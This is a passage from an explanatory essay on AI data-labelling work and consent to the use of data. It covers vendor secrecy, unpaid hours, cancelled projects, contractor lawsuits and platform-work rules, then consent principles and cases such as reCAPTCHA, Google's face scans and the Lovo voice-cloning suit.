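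Data vendors routinely give projects code names and withhold the client's name from workers. Workers who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allowed workers to describe their job only in phrases such as "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". Some workers are so afraid of losing their work that they make up their own names for the code-named projects when they discuss them online, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven.

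Vendors have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A developer orders chemistry data when its model is weak at chemistry, so a leaked order would reveal the weakness to competitors, and a leaked rubric would show how the developer is trying to fix it.

But the secrecy also keeps wages down. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the silence is like "pricing power" for the AI labs. Workers can't use their experience to ask for more money elsewhere if they can't prove it. A vendor could confirm that someone spent eight months writing and reviewing legal rubrics, and to what standard, without naming the client or revealing the rubrics. It could also disclose the pay, the likely length of a project and the reason for a dismissal without giving away any client's secrets.

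### Recruitment that looks like a scam

When Katya first reached Mercor's page and learned that she would have to talk to an AI on camera, she closed the tab. It seemed "like the sketchiest thing in the world". A fraudster might well start the same way, by passing her from one unknown company to another and filming her before she had spoken to a person.

The job was real, so Katya was wrong about the most important point. When she eventually did the interview, she found it strange but mostly pleasant. She enjoyed her first project and thought the pay was very good. But Mercor lost several weeks of her work because of her suspicion, and she might never have returned if she had found another job in the meantime.

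Mercor also pays several hundred dollars for referring a new worker. Some people have promoted Mercor so aggressively that several Reddit forums now ban any mention of it. Readers can't easily tell an honest recommendation from an attempt to earn the bonus, which is the same problem Akerlof described.

AI interviews also make it easy for vendors to waste applicants' time. When managers conduct interviews, a company has to reject hopeless applications first, because managers' time is expensive. An AI interview costs the vendor so little that it has no reason to limit the number, but each one takes the applicant just as long. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. If she made 36 applications at half an hour each, she spent 18 unpaid hours on them, or six for every job she got.

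The low cost of AI interviews can also help applicants, since a vendor can afford to interview someone whose résumé a busy manager would have ignored. Mercor began by using AI interviews to match engineers overseas with technology companies, and some of those engineers might otherwise have struggled to get an interview. Using AI interviews is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but it lets vendors collect many more applicants than they can employ.

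### What unpaid time does to pay

The hourly rate in an advertisement usually covers only the time for which the vendor pays. A worker's real rate is the advertised rate multiplied by the paid hours and divided by all the hours, including those spent on training and waiting for tasks. In one 2022 study, workers gave 22.7 hours a week, of which 7.8 were unpaid. For someone on an advertised $20 an hour, that works out as follows:

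$20 × (22.7 − 7.8) / 22.7 = $13.13

To earn a real $20 an hour, the same person would need an advertised rate of about $30.50.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. It is by AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and labour. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

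Two-thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For a worker with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week lower effective hourly pay to $13.59, and eight hours lower it to $11.76.

The survey was small, and people with a grievance may be more likely to answer a union's questions. The median is far below the rates Mercor advertises, probably because many respondents did more general work, such as rating search results. But unpaid waiting reduces a specialist's real rate by the same proportion. A lawyer on $100 an hour who waits one hour for every three paid ones earns $75 an hour overall.

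Unpaid training lowers workers' average hourly pay most when a project ends early. Suppose a project pays $45 an hour but begins with five unpaid hours of instructions and tests. A worker who then gets 100 paid hours earns about $43 an hour overall. If the client cancels after ten paid hours, the worker earns only $30 an hour overall.

Some unpaid time never appears in a company's records. Chris, who used to work in reality television, was afraid that Mercor would remove him for working too slowly, because colleagues who admitted to going over the target time were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching off the time-tracking software while he read instructions. If he still went over the target, he switched it off again and finished the task without pay. Mercor could then conclude from its own data that the target was realistic.

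### Cancelled projects

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the income to save for a flat. The company's next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. The introductory call was 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that a Mercor project was about to start.

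Surge AI often doesn't tell workers on its platform that their job has ended. They log in and find an empty list of tasks, which happens so often that they call it the "dash of death". One man in Texas, who had been teaching voice models to reply with the right amount of feeling, found that the support button no longer worked either. He never learned whether his work had been poor, he had worked too many hours, or the client had stopped paying.

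Much of the instability comes from the way developers buy data. A developer orders a batch of chemistry tasks, then pauses to see how they affect its model. It may then order a slightly different kind of task, only organic chemistry, or nothing more. If the new tasks take longer than the old ones, the vendor has quoted too low a price, and it either cuts pay or tells people to work faster. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that the clients "want to keep us in the dark", so the vendors tell their workers little as well.

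Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the company offers project work that can pause or end at any time as the client's needs change. She added that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job.

Hagberg's reply is fair about the cancellations themselves, but it doesn't explain why workers should bear nearly the whole cost. A vendor that loses one project can offset the loss with income from others, while someone like Katya has only one project. But vendors can absorb only so much risk, because about half a dozen AI companies place most of the large orders. A cancellation fee would work best if the AI company paid it, since only the AI company can decide to cancel less often.

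### The same job for less money

In 2025 Lindsay, a graphic designer in her 50s, joined about 5,000 other people on a Mercor project for Meta. They watched Instagram videos and tagged what was in them for $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the project would last until the end of the year, but ended it in early November because of "scope changes". An email then invited them to a new project, Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour.

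That was a 24% cut, and workers would have needed 31% more hours to make up for it. Mercor had also removed most chat channels, including the one for help, and disabled private messages between workers. With no team leaders to ask, people filled the remaining channels with questions about whether to repeat their tests. When they complained on Mercor's Reddit forum, the company's moderators quickly deleted the posts, and workers set up two forums of their own.

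Mercor disabled private messages and deleted complaints, which stopped workers from comparing their experiences. Such comparisons might have taught people in Akerlof's market which sellers to avoid. These actions seem unlikely to have protected Meta's methods, unless the messages revealed them. They are stronger evidence against Mercor than its code names or its AI interviewer.

Several other workers described the same thing happening more slowly. Katya's third project closely resembled her first, but paid $8 an hour less and gave her a harder task to finish in the same time. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects became more demanding and paid less as they went on. Former managers at data companies said that vendors tend to treat workers well while luring them from competitors, then let conditions slip as they compete for contracts. A vendor's early reputation may therefore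 be out of date by the time people join.

The new rate of $16 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A Mercor supervisor wrote that the company would not actively recruit in those states, but that people there who were already on the project could continue. Minimum-wage laws protect employees but not independent contractors, so Mercor could lawfully pay $16 in those states only if the workers were contractors.

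### Lawsuits over contractor status

Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before March 2026, and had already filed similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI. All the suits accuse the vendors of misclassifying employees as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime pay, breaks, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Scale AI was settling its case, but a settlement doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

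Most of these suits are in California, where the law makes it difficult to treat someone as a contractor. A company normally has to prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work.

The workers accuse the vendors of "extraordinary control" and can point to target times, compulsory video calls and threats of removal. A vendor can answer that workers choose their hours, refuse projects and work for its competitors. A company that sells rubrics will struggle to argue that writing them is outside its usual business, though Mercor might say that it only introduces experts to AI companies. The workers' lawyers also argue that the workers have no independent trade, because this is a new kind of work that the vendors teach and nobody can do outside their platforms.

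The best-paid data workers may have the weakest claims. The argument about trade applies better to someone who tags Instagram videos than to a chemist with a consulting business. California also exempts some professionals, including doctors and lawyers, from this test and applies an older one that is easier for companies to pass.

One suit, filed in December 2025, also concerns what Mercor told people about the work. It alleges that a man learned only after accepting a project that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he quit the project. The allegation is more serious than the usual complaint about code names, because the man could have made an informed choice without knowing the client's name, but not without knowing what kind of scripts he would have to read.

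### Cheating and flexible hours

Vendors defend their checks on workers by pointing out that some workers cheat. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, September 2026) reported that contractors had lost their places on ChatGPT projects after using AI for evaluation tasks. The rules banned ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and even programs that detect AI text. In *The Newest Gig Economy* (The Lowdown Blog, 2026), Mercor's spokeswoman said the company had also caught contractors using AI to criticise AI.

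Vendors also have a lemons problem, because clients pay for human judgement but can't easily tell it from a good imitation. If clients start to suspect all the data, they will pay less for all of it, including the work of people who never cheat. Some checking therefore protects honest workers as well as clients.

Vendors can also encourage the cheating they are trying to prevent. A retail expert on one project had to invent requests that would defeat an AI model. The vendor cut her target time from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software, asked two chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another make the result sound more human. She was responsible for cheating, but a vendor that cuts the time by more than half should expect some people to do the same. Longer deadlines might prevent more of this than closer monitoring.

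The vendors' best defence is that many people like the arrangement. Workers told TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that is critical of the industry, that they valued flexible and accessible work. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. A parent, or someone too ill to commute, may prefer a job with no fixed hours to a better-paid one in an office.

However, workers have flexibility only if a task that appears tonight will still be there tomorrow. On Katya's second project, new tasks appeared at half an hour's notice and hundreds of people raced to take them, so she interrupted her dinner to work. Mimi screamed at her child one evening because tasks had arrived at seven o'clock. Both women were free to refuse tasks, but they couldn't choose when to earn the money. Vendors can offer that choice if they have enough steady work, but when they keep a large surplus of workers, the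 flexibility is mostly theirs.

Katya eventually decided that Nova wasn't worth $16 an hour and applied for a job in a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours. Then she got a notification on her phone that one of her other projects had started again.

### Sama, a vendor that looked respectable

Sama had few of the usual signs of seediness. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit to relieve poverty through digital work, and it became a business in 2019. It deliberately hired people in East Africa who lived below the poverty line and had no formal job, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairwork AI report improving employment conditions for invisible internet workers*. Its staff had offices and written contracts. It was also a certified B Corporation, meaning it met certain social and environmental standards.

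In 2023 Sama invited Fairwork to assess it, and Fairwork initially scored it 0 out of 10. After Sama supplied more evidence and made or promised 24 changes, Fairwork gave it a 5 in GPAI's *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (2023), published that December. Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to 3 in a second assessment.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 |
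| Management | 0 | 0 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 5 | 3 |

The fall may reflect stricter scoring rather than worse conditions. In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for promised changes, but in 2025 it counted only changes Sama had made, and it could not confirm seven of the original 24. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks proof, so a missing point does not establish a failure. Sama also refused to give Fairwork access to its sites or let it survey all staff, so Fairwork relied on interviews with 32 current and recent workers, found partly through unions and an appeal on social media.

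Some conditions at Sama had improved. It paid above the minimum wage and on time, and matched contracts to the length of projects. When workers reported that meetings, corrections and compulsory wellness sessions could go unpaid, it changed its overtime policy to count them as working time. In August 2025 it raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya from $233 to $238, an increase of 2.3% in shillings. Fairwork considered the new salary too low to support a family, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependants.

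Sama's employees had the same trouble as Mercor's contractors when a project ended. Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for years. Between contracts, employees were "on the bench", waiting without pay to learn whether the company would rehire them. One worker called this "a sort of workplace purgatory". Workers told Fairwork that fear of the bench stopped them from complaining, and that when they asked for better pay or hours, managers told them they could quit.

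Sama therefore looked much better than its score. Mercor gave Katya good reason to be suspicious, but then paid her well, at least at first. Appearances would have told an applicant little about how either company would treat people once their project ended. Inviting inspection may also have put Sama at a disadvantage, because unrated vendors have no bad scores to explain.

The events that ended Sama began with its earlier work moderating Facebook content. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it, eliminating more than 200 jobs, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws. Moderators who lost their jobs then brought another case. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected this as "devoid of merit", according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One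 Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*.

Sama kept labelling data for Meta until 2026, when Meta ended that contract too, after reports that workers had seen private recordings. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, roughly a third of its staff in Kenya. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that most of these people worked on the Meta project. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama said it had tried to persuade the client to stay.

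*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November that Sama was closing down and selling its assets. In a letter to creditors, the company blamed the lawsuits against it. They must have been expensive, but losing Meta's business probably mattered a great deal too, and Sama had a motive to blame the people who sued it.

The closure may hurt those people too. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers are seeking redress for what they describe as exploitative conditions. If they win, a company in liquidation may not be able to pay them in full, so the ruling that they can sue Meta in Kenya is more valuable to them.

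### New rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses several practices that make vendors look seedy. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and protects people who work in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. A data vendor probably counts as a platform if it organises paid work for clients and uses software to monitor workers or make decisions about them, though courts may have to settle individual cases.

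The directive requires national law to presume that people are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise. For contracts running on 2 December, the presumption applies only from that day, so it won't help anyone claim for earlier unpaid hours.

Other parts of the directive also protect genuine contractors. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation. If software made or supported the decision, the platform must give its reasons in writing. If Surge AI closed the account of a worker in Paris, it could not lawfully leave them with an empty dashboard and a support button that doesn't work. Platforms must also give workers a way to contact one another privately, which Mercor removed when it launched Nova.

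The directive doesn't set a minimum rate or stop a client from cancelling a project, and vendors can still keep the client's name secret or recruit workers elsewhere. Glenn Danas, a lawyer who is suing Mercor and several other vendors, points out that Uber needs drivers in the city where its passengers are, whereas a data vendor can replace workers in one place with cheaper ones in another. Replacing workers this way is easier for general labelling than for work that requires knowledge of French law.

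Members of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, decided in 2025 to draft a binding convention on platform work. They took it up again at their conference in June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so data workers can't rely on one until their own government has ratified it.

Fairwork describes a bill in the Kenyan parliament that could limit outsourcing companies' liability for labour and human rights violations. The government hopes these companies will help create a million jobs. Thirty-five workers connected with the Africa Tech Workers movement have gone to court to challenge the bill.

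## What consent to the use of one's data requires

People give informed consent when they voluntarily agree to a specific use of their data that they understand. Taking payment doesn't amount to consent, because people can accept a paid project without knowing what it involves, as alleged in the lawsuit against Mercor over sexually explicit scripts.

### The elements of consent

The most developed rules about consent come from medical research, because some researchers abused their subjects. In the Tuskegee study, researchers watched syphilis progress in poor black men in the rural American South and withheld an effective treatment to avoid interrupting the study. After this and other scandals, Congress created a commission on research ethics in 1974. The commission set out its principles in the Belmont Report (1979), which the US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces in *Read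 the Belmont Report*.

The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It said researchers must tell people, among other things, the purpose of the research and their right to withdraw at any time. For data, a specific purpose and the power to withdraw should also be elements of consent, because a company can keep a recording for years and find new uses for it.

It is hard to say how much a researcher must disclose. The commission rejected disclosing only what practitioners usually tell people, because research happens where no common understanding exists yet. It also doubted that it was enough to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, because a volunteer doesn't need the procedure and may want to know much more about its risks. It therefore suggested disclosing what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia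 article, adds that in American law consent is invalid if a doctor withholds information that might matter to the decision. By that standard, a vendor could often withhold a client's name from workers, but not from a pacifist whose work will go to a weapons maker.

Researchers must also make sure that people have understood what they were told. A rushed or muddled explanation can prevent understanding, and the commission thought a short test might sometimes help. Data vendors already test whether workers understand labelling instructions, so they could also test them on what will happen to their data.

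Agreement is voluntary only if it is free of coercion, which the commission defined as a threat of harm, and of undue influence, such as an excessive or improper reward.

Withdrawing consent is harder in AI training than in a drug trial, which a patient can leave. Someone who withdraws a voice recording can ask the company to delete the file, but a model already trained on it will keep what it learned unless the developer retrains it or finds another way to remove the effect. An honest company would tell people in advance when it will be too late to withdraw.

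The commission let researchers withhold some information if the research truly required it, any undisclosed risks were minimal, and they planned to tell people afterwards where appropriate. Researchers still had to answer direct questions truthfully, and could not withhold information just because disclosing it was inconvenient.

### Why research on public data often escaped review

The Belmont principles led to the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research with people. It requires review boards to check proposed studies for possible harm. But a study generally counts as research on people only if the researcher interacts with them, intervenes in their lives or obtains private information that identifies them. Someone who downloads a public dataset may do none of these things.

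*Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) explains that the rules exempted existing public data on the assumption that it posed little risk. In 2015 the government proposed excluding most such research from review altogether. Metcalf and Crawford object that the risk depends on what researchers do with the data as well as where they found it.

In 2013, New York's taxi regulator released records of 173 million taxi rides after disguising the drivers' medallion numbers. Others quickly undid the disguise, which revealed drivers' incomes. One researcher showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims by checking who stopped at prayer times. Another combined the records with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors.

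In 2016 a group of researchers used a technique used in murder investigations to test a newspaper's claim about the identity of Banksy, the anonymous British artist. They compared the locations of Banksy's works with the suspected man's former addresses, his wife's addresses, and places where he had probably gone to school and played football. They wrote that they respected his privacy and had "only used data in the public domain".

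The Common Rule also leaves out most of what private companies do. Facebook, for example, did not need a review board's approval for an experiment that changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. A Cornell researcher helped to analyse the results, and Cornell's review board approved his part because the data already existed.

Metcalf and Crawford accept that medical rules fit data science badly, and they don't propose copying them unchanged. But even where an exemption is sensible, it means only that regulators expect little harm, not that anyone has consented.

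### Five ways consent can be missing

| What is wrong | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The person doesn't know | A company copies someone's holiday photographs into a face dataset | Telling the person, then asking |
| The person knows, but nobody asked | A novelist reads in the news that a developer is training a model on her books | Asking, and stopping if she refuses |
| The person agreed to another use | A patient lets a hospital keep a scan for treatment, and the hospital later gives it to an AI developer | Asking again |
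| The person agreed on false or thin information | Someone thinks a phone game is only a game, but it is recording their face | An honest explanation beforehand |
| Someone else agreed | The owner of a forum sells its members' posts | Asking the members |

Knowing that one's data is being used is different from agreeing to it. Someone may keep posting on a site after learning that AI companies scrape it, because their friends are there.

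Whether the patient agreed only to a different use of the scan or agreed on the basis of false information depends on what the hospital intended at the time. If it planned only to treat the patient, the original consent was sound, but the hospital needs new consent to share the scan with the AI developer. If it had already arranged to share the scan and did not tell the patient, the original consent was defective too.

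The Belmont commission allowed others to decide for someone who can't, such as an infant or a patient in a coma. Those deciding had to be likely to understand the person's situation and act in their interest, and they needed the chance to watch the research and withdraw the person from it. A parent may meet these conditions. A forum owner who sells members' data doesn't, because the members are adults who can decide for themselves and the owner profits from the sale. Similarly, a bystander filmed by a friend's smart glasses hasn't consented if only the friend accepted the terms.

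### Personal consent and copyright permission

The copyright in a portrait usually belongs to the photographer, so an AI company can buy a licence to it without the sitter's consent. Or the sitter might be happy for a model to learn from her face while the photographer refuses. A newspaper that owns its reporters' articles can license all of them, even if every reporter objects.

The law may allow some copying without the copyright owner's permission, but that wouldn't show that the author had agreed to it. A publisher's deal with an AI company may settle the question of copyright and still leave the writers as angry as before.

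### "It was public, so it was free to use"

People who defend scraping often say that the material was already public. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The person made the material public.
2. Anyone who makes material public accepts that other people may see it.
3. Anyone who accepts that other people may see it also accepts that they may use it for any purpose.
4. A company needs no further consent for a use that the person has accepted.

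The argument that posting a photograph publicly amounts to consent to its use fails for many people, because the person in a photograph often isn't the one who posted it. Those who did post their own photographs on an open page can reasonably be said to have accepted being seen, but that is weak evidence that they also agreed to have the photographs used.

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that gathering and sharing information should respect the norms of its setting, even when the information is public. These norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* attributes part of the theory's appeal to its promise of more nuance than simple divisions such as private and public.

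Bit by Bit's *Privacy* illustrates the theory with health records. Many people wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. They care about who receives the information and why, so Nissenbaum describes privacy as "a right to appropriate flow of personal information".

Suppose a widow describes her husband's last weeks on an open forum for bereaved people. Strangers can read the post, and she probably hopes it will help some of them. If an AI company copies it, the content stays the same, but the recipient is now a business and the purpose is to build a product. By Nissenbaum's standard, the widow may have a fair complaint even though anyone could read the post.

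However, norms can be unclear. If the widow wrote her post in 2012, hardly anyone had views then about training chatbots on such posts, so it is hard to say that the company broke a norm. Nissenbaum could answer that the forum had a purpose that everyone there understood. Norms also change. If companies scrape forums for long enough, people will come to expect it, but they may still have good reason to object.

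The theory is also about personal information, so it is little help to someone who wrote a public guide to spreadsheets. That author might complain about copyright or lost readers, but hardly about privacy. Some people publish material so that others can reuse it, and the claim that their material was free to use may be right.

### Whether companies can plead that asking was impossible

A company might concede that it should ideally have asked for consent, but reply that nobody can ask billions of people. Many web pages have no named author, and many authors are dead. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, the company had no duty to ask everyone.

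The company couldn't ask for consent, but it could have left the material alone, so it wasn't automatically entitled to use it. A hospital that can't trace a former patient doesn't gain the right to sell the patient's records. The impossibility of asking explains why a company didn't ask, but it excuses the company only if the use was also important enough or harmless enough to go ahead without consent.

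Sometimes that premise is true. Doctors treat unconscious patients because waiting could kill them and nearly all of them would agree to treatment. A strict rule about consent can do harm. Metcalf and Crawford describe a study in which intensive care doctors followed a checklist of accepted precautions when inserting catheters. The checklist saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, but the researchers faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner.

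The catheter study has a stronger case for an exception to the consent requirement than scraping does. Its patients benefited directly, and the doctors were only following accepted practice more carefully. An AI model may also benefit the people whose writing it was trained on, but it may compete with them for work. To meet conditions like the Belmont commission's, a company would have to show that it couldn't get adequate data another way, keep the risks minimal, and tell people what it had collected.

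The excuse that people can't be asked also covers fewer people than it seems to. A social network can ask all its users for consent when they log in, even if it can't ask the author of an anonymous web page from 2003. If it doesn't ask them, the more likely reason is that many would say no.

### Terms of service and opting out

Companies often say that users agreed to a use of their data by accepting terms of service that allowed it, but informed consent requires understanding what the terms allow. Courts hold people to contracts they haven't read, and ordinary business would be difficult if they didn't, so the terms can bind users who never gave informed consent. Metcalf and Crawford observe that consent to data research often amounts to unread terms or a vague privacy policy.

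Clearer wording would help only somewhat. *Contextual Approach to Privacy*, a later essay by Nissenbaum, argues that this whole approach wrongly assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Someone who read every word of a social network's terms in 2012, including a clause about "improving our services", could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT. A company gets much closer to real consent if it asks about one use at a time, in a sentence or two, and lets people refuse without losing their accounts.

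A company that lets people opt out assumes those who stay silent agree. This is reasonable only if they know about the choice and can refuse easily. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, and 400 of them don't want a model to learn from their posts. If half of those 400 see the notice, and half of those who see it find the right setting, 100 opt out. The company then uses the posts of 900 people, a third of whom did not want them used.

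Now suppose the company asks people to opt in. If the 600 willing users are just as likely to notice and respond, 150 opt in. Everyone whose posts the company uses has agreed, but it can't use the posts of the other 450, who wouldn't have minded.

Whether to require people to opt in or let them opt out depends on whether it does more harm to use the data of someone who objects or to leave out someone who would have agreed. Using someone's voice against their will is much worse than missing a willing speaker, so voice cloning should require opt-in consent. For something like counting common spelling mistakes, a prominent notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough. If the notice arrives after training, opting out protects people only from future uses of their data.

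### People who solved reCAPTCHA puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle websites use to tell people from computer programs, usually by asking them to type distorted characters. *reCAPTCHA* (Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, 2008) describes a version that also transcribed old books and newspapers. It displayed two words, one whose correct reading was already known and one that scanning software had failed to read. If a user typed the known word correctly, the system recorded their answer to the other word as a guess and compared it with other people's guesses.

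In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion of its puzzles and deciphered over 440 million words. A puzzle took about 13 seconds, no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA, so von Ahn and colleagues saw this as a way to use effort that people would otherwise waste.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had to solve a two-word puzzle to open a Gmail account in 2014, sued the company for not disclosing that it profited from users' transcriptions of the second word. Corley (2016), the judge in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, dismissed the case. Rojas-Lozano had accepted Google's terms of service, which applied California law and so ruled out her claim under Massachusetts law. Her California claims also failed. According to Courthouse News, Corley found no evidence that she would have refused the account if Google had told her about the profit.

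That may be a good reason to deny someone compensation, but it doesn't show that she consented. Users who thought both words were a security check didn't know they were transcribing books, so they could not have agreed to it.

Each user lost very little. If the second word took half of the 13 seconds, it used about 2.7 cents' worth of a user's time per puzzle, at the $15 an hour that was the median wage in the union survey of American data workers. That may be an overestimate, because an ordinary puzzle would have taken just as long. Across 1.2 billion puzzles, it adds up to about $32 million.

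It would also have been easy to tell people that one of the two words came from an old book, and this would not have spoiled the test as long as they couldn't tell which one. Von Ahn and colleagues thought some users accepted the puzzles more readily because they were helping to digitise books, though their evidence was mostly praise on blogs. This fits Chandler and Kapelner's finding that people labelled more images when they knew the work would help cancer researchers.

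### Face scans for five dollars

In 2019 Google wanted the face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone to work well for people with dark skin, whom earlier datasets had underrepresented. Workers for Randstad, a recruitment firm, offered black people $5 gift cards to complete a survey and play a "selfie game", which involved tasks such as following a dot on a phone screen. *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) summarises an investigation by the New York Daily News. The phone recorded people's faces as they played, and many later said they hadn't known that the forms they signed allowed Google to use the images in this way.

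Some Randstad workers told the newspaper that Google managers had instructed them to target homeless people, who were unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to the media. Google suspended the project and investigated. According to a statement published by WTSP, the company found the conduct was "in violation of our training and scripts" and moved such research to its own sites. The statement did not address the alleged instruction from managers.

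If the reports are right, these people signed after being given false or scant information, so their signatures weren't valid consent. A $50 payment wouldn't have made the consent valid, because they still wouldn't have known what they were selling. The good purpose doesn't excuse this either, since the workers could have explained it honestly and some people would probably have been glad to help.

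Choosing homeless people would make the problem worse. The Belmont commission warned researchers against choosing poor people for being easy to manipulate, and against relying on groups unlikely to benefit from the results. Few homeless people were likely to buy a Pixel 4, so few were likely to benefit from the data.

Kahn acknowledges that it is hard to get enough personal data with proper consent. But Google's contractor was already talking to people face to face, so it could have asked them properly for consent.

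### The voice actors and Lovo

Lovo sold computer-generated voices for advertisements, audiobooks and other recordings. The voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman say that it bought recordings from them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr and gave a false reason for wanting them. Oetken (2025), the judge in their lawsuit, set out their account in *Opinion and Order*. He had to presume the account true at that stage of the case.

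In October 2019 a Fiverr user, whom the lawsuit identifies as one of Lovo's founders, asked Sage for recordings. When she asked what they were for, he told her they were "test scripts for radio ads" for internal use only. Lovo paid her $400. In May 2020 another user, whom Lovo's lawyer later identified as an employee, told Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that they would not be used for anything else, received one, and was paid $1,200.

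The two actors later heard a podcast with an artificial voice that sounded just like Lehrman's. Lovo was offering clones of their voices to subscribers under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. When their lawyers complained in 2023, Lovo confirmed that it had made both clones from the Fiverr recordings, but called its use "fully permissioned".

The actors say they asked what the recordings were for before delivering anything, and that Lovo's representatives gave them false assurances. If so, they did everything one could expect of people who want to give informed consent. It is less certain whether Lovo lied from the start or changed its plans later. Lovo played Sage's real and cloned voices to investors at an event in spring 2020, only months after she made the recordings, which suggests it had the clone in mind early.

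Oetken dismissed most of the actors' copyright claims but let them pursue claims for breach of contract, misuse of their voices under New York law, and deceptive business practices. *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that copyright protects a recording against copying but doesn't protect a voice against imitation. Sage could still bring a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her actual recording in its presentations. The actors' strongest claims about the clones therefore depended on what they had agreed to and on their rights in their voices.

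Lovo filed for bankruptcy on 27 May 2026, and Oetken paused the case the next day. The company listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities can hardly include much for the actors' claims. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the court lists it as a "no-asset" case, which means creditors can expect little or nothing. The actors may never get a verdict or any compensation.

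### A worker who can't afford to refuse

Suppose a company offers a woman in Nairobi $200 for ten hours of voice recordings. It explains that it will use the recordings to train a speech model, that voice actors may lose work to the model, and that she can't withdraw once training begins. She understands all of this and would rather say no, but her rent is due and she has no other work.

The company hasn't threatened her, so it hasn't coerced her in the Belmont commission's sense. Undue influence is harder to rule out, because the commission warned that an ordinarily acceptable reward may become improper when someone is especially vulnerable. But it would be strange to protect her by treating her consent as invalid for that reason. A higher fee would then make matters worse, and she would lose the right to sell her voice while a richer person kept it.

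It makes more sense to accept her consent as valid and ask whether the company is exploiting her. Better pay would help, and so would a limit on how long the company may use her voice. More information wouldn't, because she already understands the offer.

Her consent is much more doubtful if the company threatens to remove her from her existing projects unless she agrees. Refusing would then leave her worse off than if the company had never made the offer. The man who sued Mercor over the explicit scripts says he faced similar pressure.

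## The record of data taken from people without their knowledge

Face recognition researchers used to ask people before photographing them. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 collections of face images from 1976 to 2019, which together hold 145 million images of 17.7 million people. In the early years, researchers recruited volunteers, set up the lighting and labelled the pictures by hand. Their reports often mention the volunteers' consent and who owned the photographs.

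American government agencies put $6.5 million into FERET, the best-known of these early collections. Its organisers held 15 photography sessions between 1993 and 1996 and collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. If all the money had gone on the photographs, they would have cost about $5,400 per person.

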